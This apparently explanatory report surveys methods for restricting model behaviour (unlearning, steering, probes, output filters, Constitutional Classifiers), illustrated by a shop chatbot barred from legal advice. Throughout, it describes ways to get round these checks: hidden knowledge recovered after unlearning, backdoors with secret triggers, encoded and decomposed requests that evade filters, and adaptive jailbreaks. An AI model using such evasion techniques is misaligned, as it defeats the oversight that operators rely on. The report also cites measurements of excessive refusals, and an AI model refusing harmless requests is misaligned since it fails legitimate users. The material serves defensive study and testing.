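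The first piece of evidence comes from scoring the same questions in two ways, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The usual test asks for a letter from A to D, and some of the models scored close to 25% on it, no better than guessing. The other test leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. On this test, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

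Some of the correct answers probably ranked first because they sounded more plausible, which might often happen even in a model with no specialist knowledge. Plausibility doesn't explain the second piece of evidence, which came from changing the models' internal computations. With two of the methods, reversing part of the change that unlearning had made raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. An intervention that small could hardly have taught the models the answers. The increase also suggests that the ranking test misses some hidden knowledge, so the nine models that did better on it haven't necessarily forgotten more.

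Shone and Dunlap found two main forms of hiding. In one, text about cybersecurity acts like a trigger that disrupts the model's computation. Most of the methods that looked best on the usual test work this way. In the other, the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it close to the output. Several methods do this by strengthening neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. Either form may stop a casual user, but both are closer to a built-in conditional control than to deletion.

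Removing the knowledge properly is hard partly because of how models store it. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap traced how a model recalls individual facts. For 15 of 18 facts, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before the model got the fact wrong. These neurons usually represented related concepts, not just the fact. After they changed the neurons used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. The neurons that the shop's developer would change to delete knowledge of small-claims courts might well also help the model explain refunds. Changing them might also make the model replace a correct legal statement with a confident wrong one.

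Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a controlled Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten facts, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested they had not. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the highest rate at which the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts was 84.3% of tests. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that the field can't yet certify that any deployed method has truly removed knowledge.

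It may be easier to choose where a model will store hazardous knowledge than to find it after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this in a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The method adds new experts and restricts the training updates so that hazardous material mainly changes those. The developer can then keep the full model for authorised users and publish a version without the added experts. The public version has almost the same general ability. This resembles a nested network with two settings, except that the public version doesn't contain the added experts' weights.

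The reduced version needed a light round of ordinary unlearning to remove the target knowledge about as well as the strongest unlearning methods, which suggests that some of the knowledge was stored outside the removable experts. After standard fine-tuning, it scored lower on hazardous questions than any other method that left the model usable. Legal advice would be harder to confine than hazardous material, because the developer would have to decide which experts should learn from each training text about warranties or refunds.

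## Testing whether the restriction holds and what it damages

The shop's developer needs to test any restriction in the finished system, running exactly as it will for customers. Before testing, they should write down the layers, strength and thresholds, and the results that would count as a pass. If they adjust the settings after seeing the results, they need new test prompts. They also need to retest whenever they change the strength, because a vector like the one Hewitt found, which works for four tasks at four strengths, could pass at one strength and do something unrelated at another.

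### Six things to test

The developer should run the same prompts through four versions of the model: one with no control, one with the control, one with a random change of the same size, and one with a plain instruction not to give legal advice. If the random change works as well as the control, the effect doesn't come from the chosen direction. The shop may not need the control if the instruction works just as well.

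| Test | What the shop could try | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Legal questions asked openly, late in a conversation, in another language, or inside a refund request | The reply assesses the customer's chances in court, perhaps after a disclaimer |
| Unrelated abilities | Adding up an order, explaining delivery times, standard exams | Wrong totals, or the same answer letter chosen again and again |
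| Harmless requests | Questions that sound legal, such as how long a guarantee lasts | The model refuses or sends the customer to a lawyer |
| Other safety behaviours | Requests for another customer's address, or false claims the model should correct | The model agrees to something it used to decline, or flatters the customer |
| Free-text quality | Full-length replies that people read | Repetition, invented facts or sudden changes of subject |
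| Testers who know the defence | Skilled people who know how the control works and can keep trying | Someone finds a wording that works repeatedly |

The developer has to report all six results at the same settings, because a model can avoid giving legal advice by refusing every message, and a model with no restriction will never refuse a question about guarantees.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

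Developers usually have another language model judge the replies because there are too many for people to read. Activation methods make judging harder because they sometimes cause the tested model to write nonsense, which the judge may count as either a harmful reply or a successful block.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, propose a test protocol that addresses the first error. They studied interventions that weaken refusal, and counted a reply as harmful only if a judge labelled it unsafe and it passed automatic checks for coherence. The checks measure length, word variety, proportion of letters and repeated phrases. One very strong intervention left only 31% of replies coherent. A person read 30 of its replies that the judge had labelled unsafe but that failed the coherence checks, and found all 30 meaningless. The same person read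 30 replies from a weaker intervention that had met both criteria, and found 25 of them harmful. The sample was small and had only one reader, but the results suggest that the coherence rule removes mostly false alarms.

The rule doesn't catch every error. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the first judge rated 47.7% of replies unsafe and coherent after an intervention on SAE features. A second judge, trained to recognise whether a reply carries out the harmful request, put the figure at 0.8%. When the researchers instead steered the same model along a single direction, the two judges gave 42.3% and 36.3%. The judges disagreed much more about the SAE intervention, so they ranked the two methods in opposite order.

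The shop's developer should therefore check the judge against human decisions on both steered and ordinary replies. They should also sort replies into four groups: legal opinions, good answers without a legal opinion, unnecessary refusals and incoherent text. Suppose the control cuts legal opinions from 200 to 10 in 500 test conversations, but 150 of the other replies are incoherent. A report that legal opinions fell from 40% to 2% would be accurate but would omit that 30% of the replies were unusable.

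### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Exams such as MMLU are popular for measuring side effects because software can mark them. However, the model usually needs to produce only one token per question, while a reply to a customer runs to several hundred. If steering gave the model a 0.5% chance of going wrong at each token, it would still answer 99.5% of exam questions as before, but it would complete only about 22% (0.995³⁰⁰) of 300-token replies without an error.

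Real models show similar gaps between tests. When Luo and colleagues switched off 1,600 randomly chosen SAE features in Gemma-2-9B, its MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.1%, and it still refused almost no harmless requests. But its accuracy on GSM8K, where the model must write out its working, fell from 70% to 38%. A developer who checked only MMLU and refusals would have thought the change almost harmless. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post on steering, Harabor, Ye and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers.

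The same multiple-choice format can also hide knowledge that a restriction was supposed to remove. Shone and Dunlap found that unlearned models failed when asked for a letter but still ranked the right answer first. A lower exam score therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. When the stronger clamp tested by O'Brien and colleagues almost halved Phi-3 Mini's MMLU accuracy, the model chose answer C far more often than any other letter, so at least some of the loss came from a distortion in how it answered. Accuracy fell in every group of subjects, including mathematics. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it fell from 65.0% to 53.8%.

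Reading the replies can reveal errors that don't show up in any score. After the researchers clamped the philosophy feature, Phi-3 Mini wrote that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The shop would want to know whether its own control makes the model invent products or refund rules.

The measured damage also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. O'Brien and colleagues used two collections, and the stronger clamp raised refusals from 6% to 68% on one and from 22% to 46% on the other. The second collection came from XSTest, a standard test for excessive refusal, and contains prompts that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A developer who used it alone would have seen refusals roughly double and missed the elevenfold increase on the first collection. XSTest's unsafe prompts were also nearly useless for measuring the clamp's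 benefit, because the unsteered model already refused 90.5% of them. The shop should include real customer messages in its tests, since no public collection will contain many questions about sofas.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Changes in a model's manners or honesty can matter as much to the shop as lost ability. The broadest evidence on such changes comes from *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which compared five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using 17 datasets. The researchers steered three behaviours, increasing harmful text generation and reducing bias and hallucination. After each intervention, they tested the model on the behaviours they had not steered, including reasoning, moral judgment, political views and sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user).

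They measure a method's effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that it achieves, averaged over the steered behaviours:

effectiveness = average of (y_steered − y) / (1 − y)

Here y is the score before steering and 1 is the best possible score. Raising a score from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. A gain of one percentage point can therefore produce a high value when the starting score is close to the maximum. Their second measure, entanglement, is how much scores on other behaviours shift. It includes changes that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as a model agreeing more often with left-wing opinions.

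In both models, projecting out a difference-in-means direction was the most effective method but caused the most entanglement. Setting the component to its average for the contrasting examples, instead of to zero, was less effective but had notably smaller side effects. Steering only when a condition is met produced most of the best trade-offs. The researchers normally rejected any direction that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Dropping this check often made steering slightly more effective but increased side effects.

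Scores on reasoning tests and TruthfulQA changed relatively little. Earlier studies of refusal steering had mostly used these tests to look for side effects. Sycophancy and anthropomorphism, a model's tendency to describe itself as human-like, changed more. The steered behaviours also affected each other. For example, reducing bias could change how often a model hallucinated. A control on legal advice could therefore make the shop's model agree with a customer's mistaken account of the returns policy while leaving its benchmark scores almost unchanged.

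These experiments are better evidence that such side effects occur than of how large they are. The tests for sycophancy and anthropomorphism had 110 prompts each, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The researchers also cut off written answers at 64 tokens, so they could have missed what a model would have written next. Because they steered models towards harmful text, their results on refusal may not apply to a control that adds refusals.

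Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering a model for an unrelated purpose can weaken its existing safeguards. The shop's control might therefore stop legal opinions while making the model less likely to refuse much more harmful requests. For this reason too, the developer should rerun every safety test that the original model passed, including those unrelated to the law.

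### Comparing a control with random changes and with its rivals

The experiment in *Ghost Hunt* shows why every test should include the random comparison. It dealt with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have names indicating that their refusals were removed. Most come from individuals, and a person who downloads one can't easily tell whether it also contains a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues therefore tried to use activation steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

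Researchers built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used for probes to detect models with hidden bad behaviour. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. Without that comparison, the researchers might have mistaken the effects of a general disturbance for success. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger.

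Anthropic had cautioned that its probes may have worked partly because of how its researchers inserted the backdoors. Even a probe that detects a backdoor perfectly may not provide a direction that removes it, just as steering mostly failed to correct medical hazards that a probe could detect. *Ghost Hunt*'s negative result is evidence against one method that takes little compute, tested in fairly small models, and doesn't rule out other ways of choosing the direction. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) separates the differences between pairs of prompts into their components, and reports an effective defence against several kinds of backdoor.

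When two real controls are compared, one may look less damaging only because it restricts less. Suppose control A cuts legal opinions from 40% to 20% and lowers exam accuracy by one point, while control B cuts them to 2% and lowers accuracy by six points. The developer can weaken B until it also reaches 20% and then compare the damage, which is called matching by effect. They can instead match by size, adjusting both controls to change the activations by the same average amount and then comparing their effects.

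Luo and colleagues tested the popular claim that intervening on a few SAE features is more precise than steering along an ordinary direction. They compared the two methods on Gemma-2-9B, matched by effect. Both did similar damage at a moderate effect, but at a stronger one the SAE intervention lowered scores by 2.2 more points on MMLU and 4.7 more on GSM8K than ordinary steering did.

The first comparison at matched sizes favoured the SAE, but it was unfair because the ordinary method spread its change over every layer, while the SAE method made its whole change at one layer. The researchers then repeated the test with the ordinary direction applied only at the SAE's layer. The table shows how many more coherent harmful replies the SAE intervention produced, in percentage points. The experiment aimed to weaken refusal, so a higher number means a stronger effect. A size of 0.20 means the activation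 moved by a fifth of its length.

| Size of the change | SAE compared with steering at every layer | SAE compared with steering at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 |
| About 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 |
| About 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 |

The SAE's advantage turned into a disadvantage at every size, and the second judge gave the same result. The SAE intervention also had a large advantage over steering at every layer on Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Gemma-2-27B, but the researchers did not run the same-layer comparison on those models, so it is unclear whether that advantage would hold.

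For the shop, matching by effect is more useful because customers notice whether the model gives legal advice and whether it can still explain a refund. The size of the change inside the model is at best a rough guide to either. The direction of the change also matters. Luo and colleagues found that ordinary steering preserved the model's abilities better than SAE features did for adding refusals.

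### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 randomly drawn conversations and finds no legal opinions. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For any large number n of trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations. One failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

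For the shop's limit of one failure in 1,000, that means 3,000 conversations without a failure, as before. Such a test can easily reject a good control. A control with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. A larger test can allow a few failures. With 20,000 conversations, up to 12 failures would still show with 95% confidence that the control meets the limit, and the same control would pass about 79% of the time.

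The calculation also depends on what the developer counts as a trial:

- Ten rewordings of each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent trials. If all the rewordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is closer to the one for 100 trials, which is 3%.
- If one conversation in a hundred includes a legal question, 1,000 random conversations contain only about ten. No failures in ten gives a bound of about 26% for the conversations in which the control has anything to do.
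- If the judge misses a fifth of all legal opinions, finding none in 1,000 conversations gives a bound of about 0.37% instead of 0.3%.

The developer should therefore test the control on random conversations, to estimate how often customers will get legal advice, and separately on legal questions alone, to estimate how often the control fails when a customer asks one.

### Testers who know the defence

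Neither bound applies to a customer who keeps rewording a request until one version works. BarrierSteer stopped every fixed attack on Gemma in its tests but let through 53% of those that adapted to it. The shop needs testers who know what the control does and roughly what triggers it, but who can only send messages, as a customer would. They should be able to see each reply, change their approach and try again. The developer should record how many attempts and how much time each success took, then repeat the successful wording many times, because one that works in eight out of ten attempts is a much more serious failure than one that worked once by chance.

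These testers should use whole conversations. O'Brien and colleagues compared their clamp with attention steering, which increases a model's attention to a safety instruction in its prompt. Attention steering raised the share of unsafe single messages that Phi-3 Mini refused from 58% to 92%, but it also raised the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 56% to 68%. Testers should also check each topic separately, because the average can improve while one topic gets worse. The weaker clamp cut the average success rate of these multi-message attacks from 56% to 43%, but on one of the five topics it rose from 24% to 28%. That increase may be due to chance, but the developer would need to investigate it before claiming that the control helps on every topic.

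### Failures found by editing activations

Researchers can also test a control by changing the activations directly instead of writing prompts. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a suppressed behaviour can return while the clamped SAE features keep their values. A clamp that changes a behaviour may therefore not block every way the model can produce it. It matters a great deal to the shop whether a customer could cause the same failure by typing a prompt.

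*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt can produce a given steered activation. Prompts consist of whole tokens, so the activations they can produce are separate points with gaps between them. Suppose activations were single numbers and prompts could produce only 0.21, 0.50 and 0.83. Steering that added 0.1 to each would give 0.31, 0.60 and 0.93, none of which a prompt could produce. Prompts can produce vastly more activations in a real model, but these are still separate points.

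The proof also covers realistic steering, where the vector isn't random. Mishra and colleagues show that a difference-in-means vector, which the developer computes from the model's own activations, still misses the reachable points. This result assumes that the model's weights come from ordinary random starting values and a finite amount of training, and that its layers use smooth functions of a common kind. Someone could also deliberately choose a vector that turns one prompt's activation into another's at a particular token, but the two sequences of activations would almost surely separate again at the next token.

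In experiments on three open models, researchers looked for prompts that would reproduce steered activations. They tried an algorithm that recovers the prompt behind an ordinary activation, as well as prompts filled with examples. Neither approach found a match.

The theorem concerns only exact equality between activations. Mishra and colleagues sometimes conclude from it that no prompt produces the steered behaviour, which doesn't follow. Many different activations lead to the same next token, and an activation very close to a steered one may well lead to the same reply. For example, a steering vector and an instruction in the prompt can each make a model refuse a request. The proof also treats activations as exact numbers, whereas computers round them. The theorem is strong evidence against assuming that every internal failure has a matching prompt, but it can't show that a particular failure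 has none.

A failure found by editing activations therefore doesn't show that a user could cause it. The shop's developer should ask the testers to look for a prompt with the same effect. The failure counts against the claim about customers only if they find one, but it counts either way against any claim about people who hold the weights, who can edit activations themselves. The test report should present the two kinds of result separately and state which adversary each applies to.

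The proof also implies that even testing every possible prompt on the original model would miss the internal states that steering creates. Whenever the shop's control acts, it puts the model into such states, so the safety tests that the model's maker ran before release don't automatically apply to the version that talks to the shop's customers.

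## What filters on generated text can and cannot guarantee

An output filter works on the finished text, unlike the controls examined so far. Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set P, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as "I am unable to answer". The filter's guarantees depend mostly on how the operator defines P.

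### Rules about wording and rules about meaning

A syntactic filter defines P by the characters in the text. For example, it might block every reply that contains the phrase "small-claims court". Software can check this exactly, so the shop can guarantee that no customer will read that phrase. But a legal opinion that uses other words or misspells the phrase will still get through, and the filter also blocks "We can't advise you about the small-claims court".

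A semantic filter defines P by what the text means. The shop's policy is semantic, because it forbids opinions on a customer's legal position however the model words them. The filter needs a judge to decide whether "most people in your situation get their money back" is such an opinion. The judge is usually another language model, which makes mistakes.

Glukhov and colleagues propose a strict syntactic filter that permits only replies built from approved templates. The shop could write 200 replies with blanks for order numbers and dates, and let the model choose among them. Staff can read all 200, and ordinary software can check what goes into the blanks. This does guarantee something about meaning, because customers receive only replies that a person has approved. But the model can no longer answer questions that nobody foresaw. If the shop restricted the questions in the same way, and the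 model always gave the same answer to the same question, a lookup table could replace the model.

### Undecidability and programs

The first argument against semantic filters concerns programs, which language models often write. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

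To see why, suppose a filter could always determine whether a program deletes the user's files. For any harmless computation, someone could write a program that runs it and then deletes the files. This program deletes the files only if the computation finishes, so the filter would also determine whether the computation finishes. No algorithm can do that for every computation, because the halting problem is undecidable.

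Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can determine in general whether text is permissible. This follows if the rules for permissibility include rules about what programs do, but it gives no reason to think that a rule about legal advice is undecidable. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce replies of limited length. Only finitely many replies exist up to a given length, so a complete list of correct verdicts exists, although nobody could write it down.

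The theorem also rules out only filters that are right about every program. A filter that blocks every program it can't verify as safe will never let an unsafe one through, but it will block many safe ones. Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as evidence that verifying a program's behaviour is hard in practice too.

### Replies with a hidden meaning

The second argument does apply to replies of limited length. It rests on two assumptions:

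- If a text is impermissible, an encoded version of it is also impermissible when the reader can decode it.
- The model can follow an instruction to apply any reversible transformation to its answer.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that if the filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse, the set P of permitted texts must contain either every text or none.

Suppose the shop permits text A, "Your refund will arrive on Friday", and forbids text B, "You would probably win in court". The model and a customer could use a reversible transformation that swaps A and B, so that the customer learns B when the model sends A. The filter receives only A, which looks the same whether or not they are using the swap. To be certain of blocking B, the shop must therefore block A as well. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, so a shop that wants to be certain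 of blocking even one text must block them all.

The argument depends on inferring that the filter must block A because A might mean B to somebody. That inference holds only if the shop demands certainty. A statistical claim about conversations like last month's could still be true, since hardly any customers use codes, but the shop could not promise that the filter would stop a determined adversary.

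The assumptions can also fail. The customer has to tell the model which transformation to use, so a filter that reads the customer's messages as well as the reply may catch the instruction. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict theorem doesn't cover such filters. A model may also be unable to apply the transformation. In their 2024 demonstration, GPT-4-turbo gave an intelligible answer in one well-known code but produced nonsense when the code was changed slightly. This inability offers less protection as models improve, particularly if they can run programs.

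The theorem mostly does not apply to the approved list of 200 replies, because an encoded legal opinion would almost never match one of them. But the choice of reply can also carry information, up to log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits each time. An opinion that takes 300 bits to express would need at least 40 replies, within the shop's limit of 50 messages a day. Even a choice between two permitted replies can carry one bit, so in the worst case a filter prevents all leakage only if it always returns the same text.

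### Harmless answers that add up

A customer might ask in separate conversations how long the guarantee lasts, what counts as a manufacturing fault and which consumer law the warranty refers to. Each answer is permissible, but the customer may be able to work out from all three whether they would win in court. A filter that checks one reply at a time can't block the combination. The method's use to an adversary is limited, because they must know which pieces to ask for and how to put them together. Glukhov and colleagues note that every forbidden text consists of harmless letters, but someone who can already arrange them correctly doesn't need the model.

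Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a set of replies teaches an adversary instead of asking whether each reply is permissible. If the adversary gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p before the conversations and q afterwards, the leakage is:

q log₂(q/p)

If the adversary's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, that counts as 0.9 × log₂ 9 ≈ 2.9 bits of leakage. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but it counts as only 0.03 bits because the final probability is still very low. On hazardous biology questions, one automated adversary combined answers to innocent-looking questions and achieved an average leakage of 0.59, compared with 0.28 for a standard jailbreak method, while triggering the safety filter less often.

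They also prove that if the expected leakage of each reply is at most ε, then k replies leak at most kε plus a term for dependence between the replies, which is zero in simple cases. One way to enforce the limit is to give the real answer with probability t and an uninformative one otherwise. Here t is ε divided by the most that any reply could leak. Suppose the shop allows one bit over 50 replies, so ε is 0.02, and the most revealing reply would leak 2 bits. Then t is 0.01, and the model gives a real answer to only one in a hundred, on average, of the questions to which the shop applies this rule.

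That mechanism is crude, but any mechanism with such a limit provably also restricts what honest users can learn about closely related matters. The shop would also need to know the largest possible leakage for any adversary, which would be very hard to calculate for a real model.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Filters add cost and delay, so providers usually make them much smaller than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that this difference can defeat a filter on prompts. Their main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computing. In the classic version, opening the puzzle means squaring a number r over and over, t times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division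 by a large number n:

r → r² → r⁴ → r⁸ → … → r^(2ᵗ) (mod n)

The person who made n by multiplying two primes can use those primes to skip to the final result. Everyone else apparently has to do the steps in order, even with extra computers. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut without the primes, so the theorem is conditional.

The theorem shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way of writing prompts that make it reply harmfully, and that no filter much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the harmless ones. Writing varied text involves random choices, and the proof uses those choices to encode a locked message. A filter without time to unlock the message can't distinguish it from random choices, but the constructed model has time to unlock it and follow it.

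Ball and colleagues prove several versions of the result. They also assume one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| Type of filter | Filter's computing power | Main assumption | What the proof constructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles and one-way functions | A model that opens locked messages from anyone |
| Prompt filter | Any feasible amount | One-way functions | A model that shares a secret key with the adversary |
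| Prompt filter | Any feasible amount | Public-key encryption | A model with a public key that anyone can use |
| Output filter | Can exceed the model's | Time-lock puzzles | A model and a measure of harm to go with it |

The last row may be less worrying for the shop than it looks, although the filter fails even if it has more computing power than the model. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that the proof changes the model and the definition of harm together. The constructed model hides a message in its reply, and the reply counts as harmful because the new measure of harm can detect that message. The measure must therefore be able to do a computation that the filter can't.

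The output theorem has little bearing on harm that is easy to recognise, as a legal opinion in plain English usually is. Ball and colleagues say an output filter is trivial to build in such cases, although that understates how hard borderline replies are to classify. The theorem is more relevant when harm appears only later, as in their example of a plan to cut a company's costs that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

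All four results prove that such models exist, not that any deployed model is one of them. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues conceded that their models behave in a "contrived" way. In the 2026 revision, they call the behaviour "stylized" and argue that real models sometimes behave differently in training and deployment, though they acknowledge that this doesn't amount to their construction. They also move the versions with keys and the philosophical claim in the old title to the appendix. The main prompt and output theorems are essentially the same.

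The theorems show that no fast prompt filter works for every possible model, but they leave open whether a particular filter works for a particular model. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* therefore goes further than the theorems do. An existence proof like this matters most to someone who must approve a model without looking inside it, such as a regulator, because they can't rule out that the filter fails for that model. It matters less to a developer who knows how the model was made. There is also some practical evidence of a gap. In tests by Ball and colleagues, writing jailbreak prompts in simple codes raised the share that passed one small filter from 34% to between 66% and 88%.

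### What access to the model's internals changes

Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's architecture and weights, along with computing resources comparable to the model's own. Glukhov and colleagues set internal methods aside for lack of clear guarantees. These positions are compatible, because a proof that filters fail without access to the internals doesn't show that a control with access will succeed.

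Even full access to a model is not always enough to detect a hidden behaviour. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes an earlier proof by Shafi Goldwasser and others that, for one class of models, no efficient test can reveal a backdoor, even with access to every weight and the training data.

According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), those proofs cover only single-layer networks with random weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models but depends on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. The proofs are also about detection, and a developer may be able to remove a behaviour without detecting it.

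**Transformed text.** An internal control partly avoids this obstacle. In the swap example, the customer receives A either way, but a model using the swap may have to represent B before turning it into A, and a probe might detect that. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) tested a probe for harmful intent on requests written in five codes. The probe's AUROC was only about 0.60 when Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read the codes. After the model was fine-tuned to read them, the same probe reached up to 0.989, close to its 0.999 on plain text. The low score on unreadable codes matters less, since a model that can't read a request is unlikely to answer it usefully.

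*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports over 99% detection accuracy with similar probes, including on codes absent from their training data. It also reports at least 100 directions, at right angles to each other, that were each enough to detect the harm. That makes detection easier but projection harder. He, Sel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test adversaries who adapt to the probe. Nothing guarantees that a model will represent B in a form that a probe can detect.

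Suppose three accounts each ask the service one harmless question. They may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. A text filter can't tell which, because the messages are the same in both cases. A probe inside the model can't either, because identical messages produce identical activations. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* for activations, token scores, replies and anything else the service computes from the requests.

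They also measured how many harmless requests a defender would have to block to stop the combinations, using 91 forbidden programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. Even an ideal defender would have to block 17.5% of those harmless requests to stop every task if adversaries can't retry and their accounts look the same as honest users' accounts. A defender can do much better if honest users return under recognisable accounts while adversaries use new ones, but this advantage disappears if adversaries can keep retrying and learn from what the service blocks.

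An internal restriction could remove one necessary piece from the model, but honest customers would lose it too, and the shop has to keep explaining its guarantee. The shop would do better to link each account to a verified purchase, which would also make new accounts more expensive.

**Limited computing power.** An internal control can partly avoid this obstacle because a probe uses the results of the model's own work. In the prompt-filter proof, the constructed model unlocks the message and then answers it as an ordinary model would, so a probe at that stage could read the request in plain form. In the output-filter proof, a probe could read the message before the model locks it. But a different model could keep the message in a form that a small probe can't decode, and the probe would then have the same disadvantage as an external filter.

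A restriction that applies to every request can block the message without detecting it, provided the model can't do the computation that opens it. The nested networks described earlier may not prevent that computation, because they limit the size of each step, while a time-lock puzzle depends on the number of steps. A cap on how long the model may compute before replying would limit the number of steps. If the filter also had a similar amount of computing time, the time-lock theorem for prompt filters would no longer apply.

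## Choosing, combining and operating the controls

A control inside the model has access to more information than a text filter, but far fewer people can install one. A company that uses a closed model, such as Claude or Gemini, usually can't access its activations, so it is limited to instructions, filters, account limits and the provider's own safeguards. The furniture shop could use controls inside the model only if its developer ran an open model.

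| | Steering | Erasure | Probe that triggers a block | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it works from | Activations at chosen layers | Activations at chosen layers | Activations, usually at every token | The reply, and perhaps the whole conversation |
| What it can promise | The software makes a specified change to the activations | On the fitting data, no linear predictor has a lower convex loss than a constant guess | A measured catch rate on traffic like the test set | Exact blocking of listed wording, or a measured catch rate for meaning |
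| Running cost | Usually small | Small | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for a word list, a fifth or more of the model's compute for a large classifier |
| False alarms | Constant steering alters every reply; conditional steering is as good as its detector | It alters every reply | They depend on the threshold | They depend on the threshold or the list |
| Ease of audit | Hard, because a vector doesn't show which replies it will change | Easy to check the averages, hard to predict the effect on text | Fairly easy, because each block has a score and a place in the text | Easiest, because anyone can read the blocked text |
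| Who can apply it | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Anyone who handles the reply before the customer does |

The shop's policy is about text, but the guarantees for steering and erasure are about activations. This favours the controls in the last two columns, which are also the ones AI companies have tried on live traffic.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

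Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that checked prompts and replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content and trained the classifiers on examples generated from it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised compute costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

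When separate classifiers checked the prompt and the reply, an attacker could disguise an exchange so that neither looked harmful alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. This exchange classifier was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so they added a smaller classifier to screen every exchange first. In the final system, a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 does the screening. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it.

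Paid testers attacked each version. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
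| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

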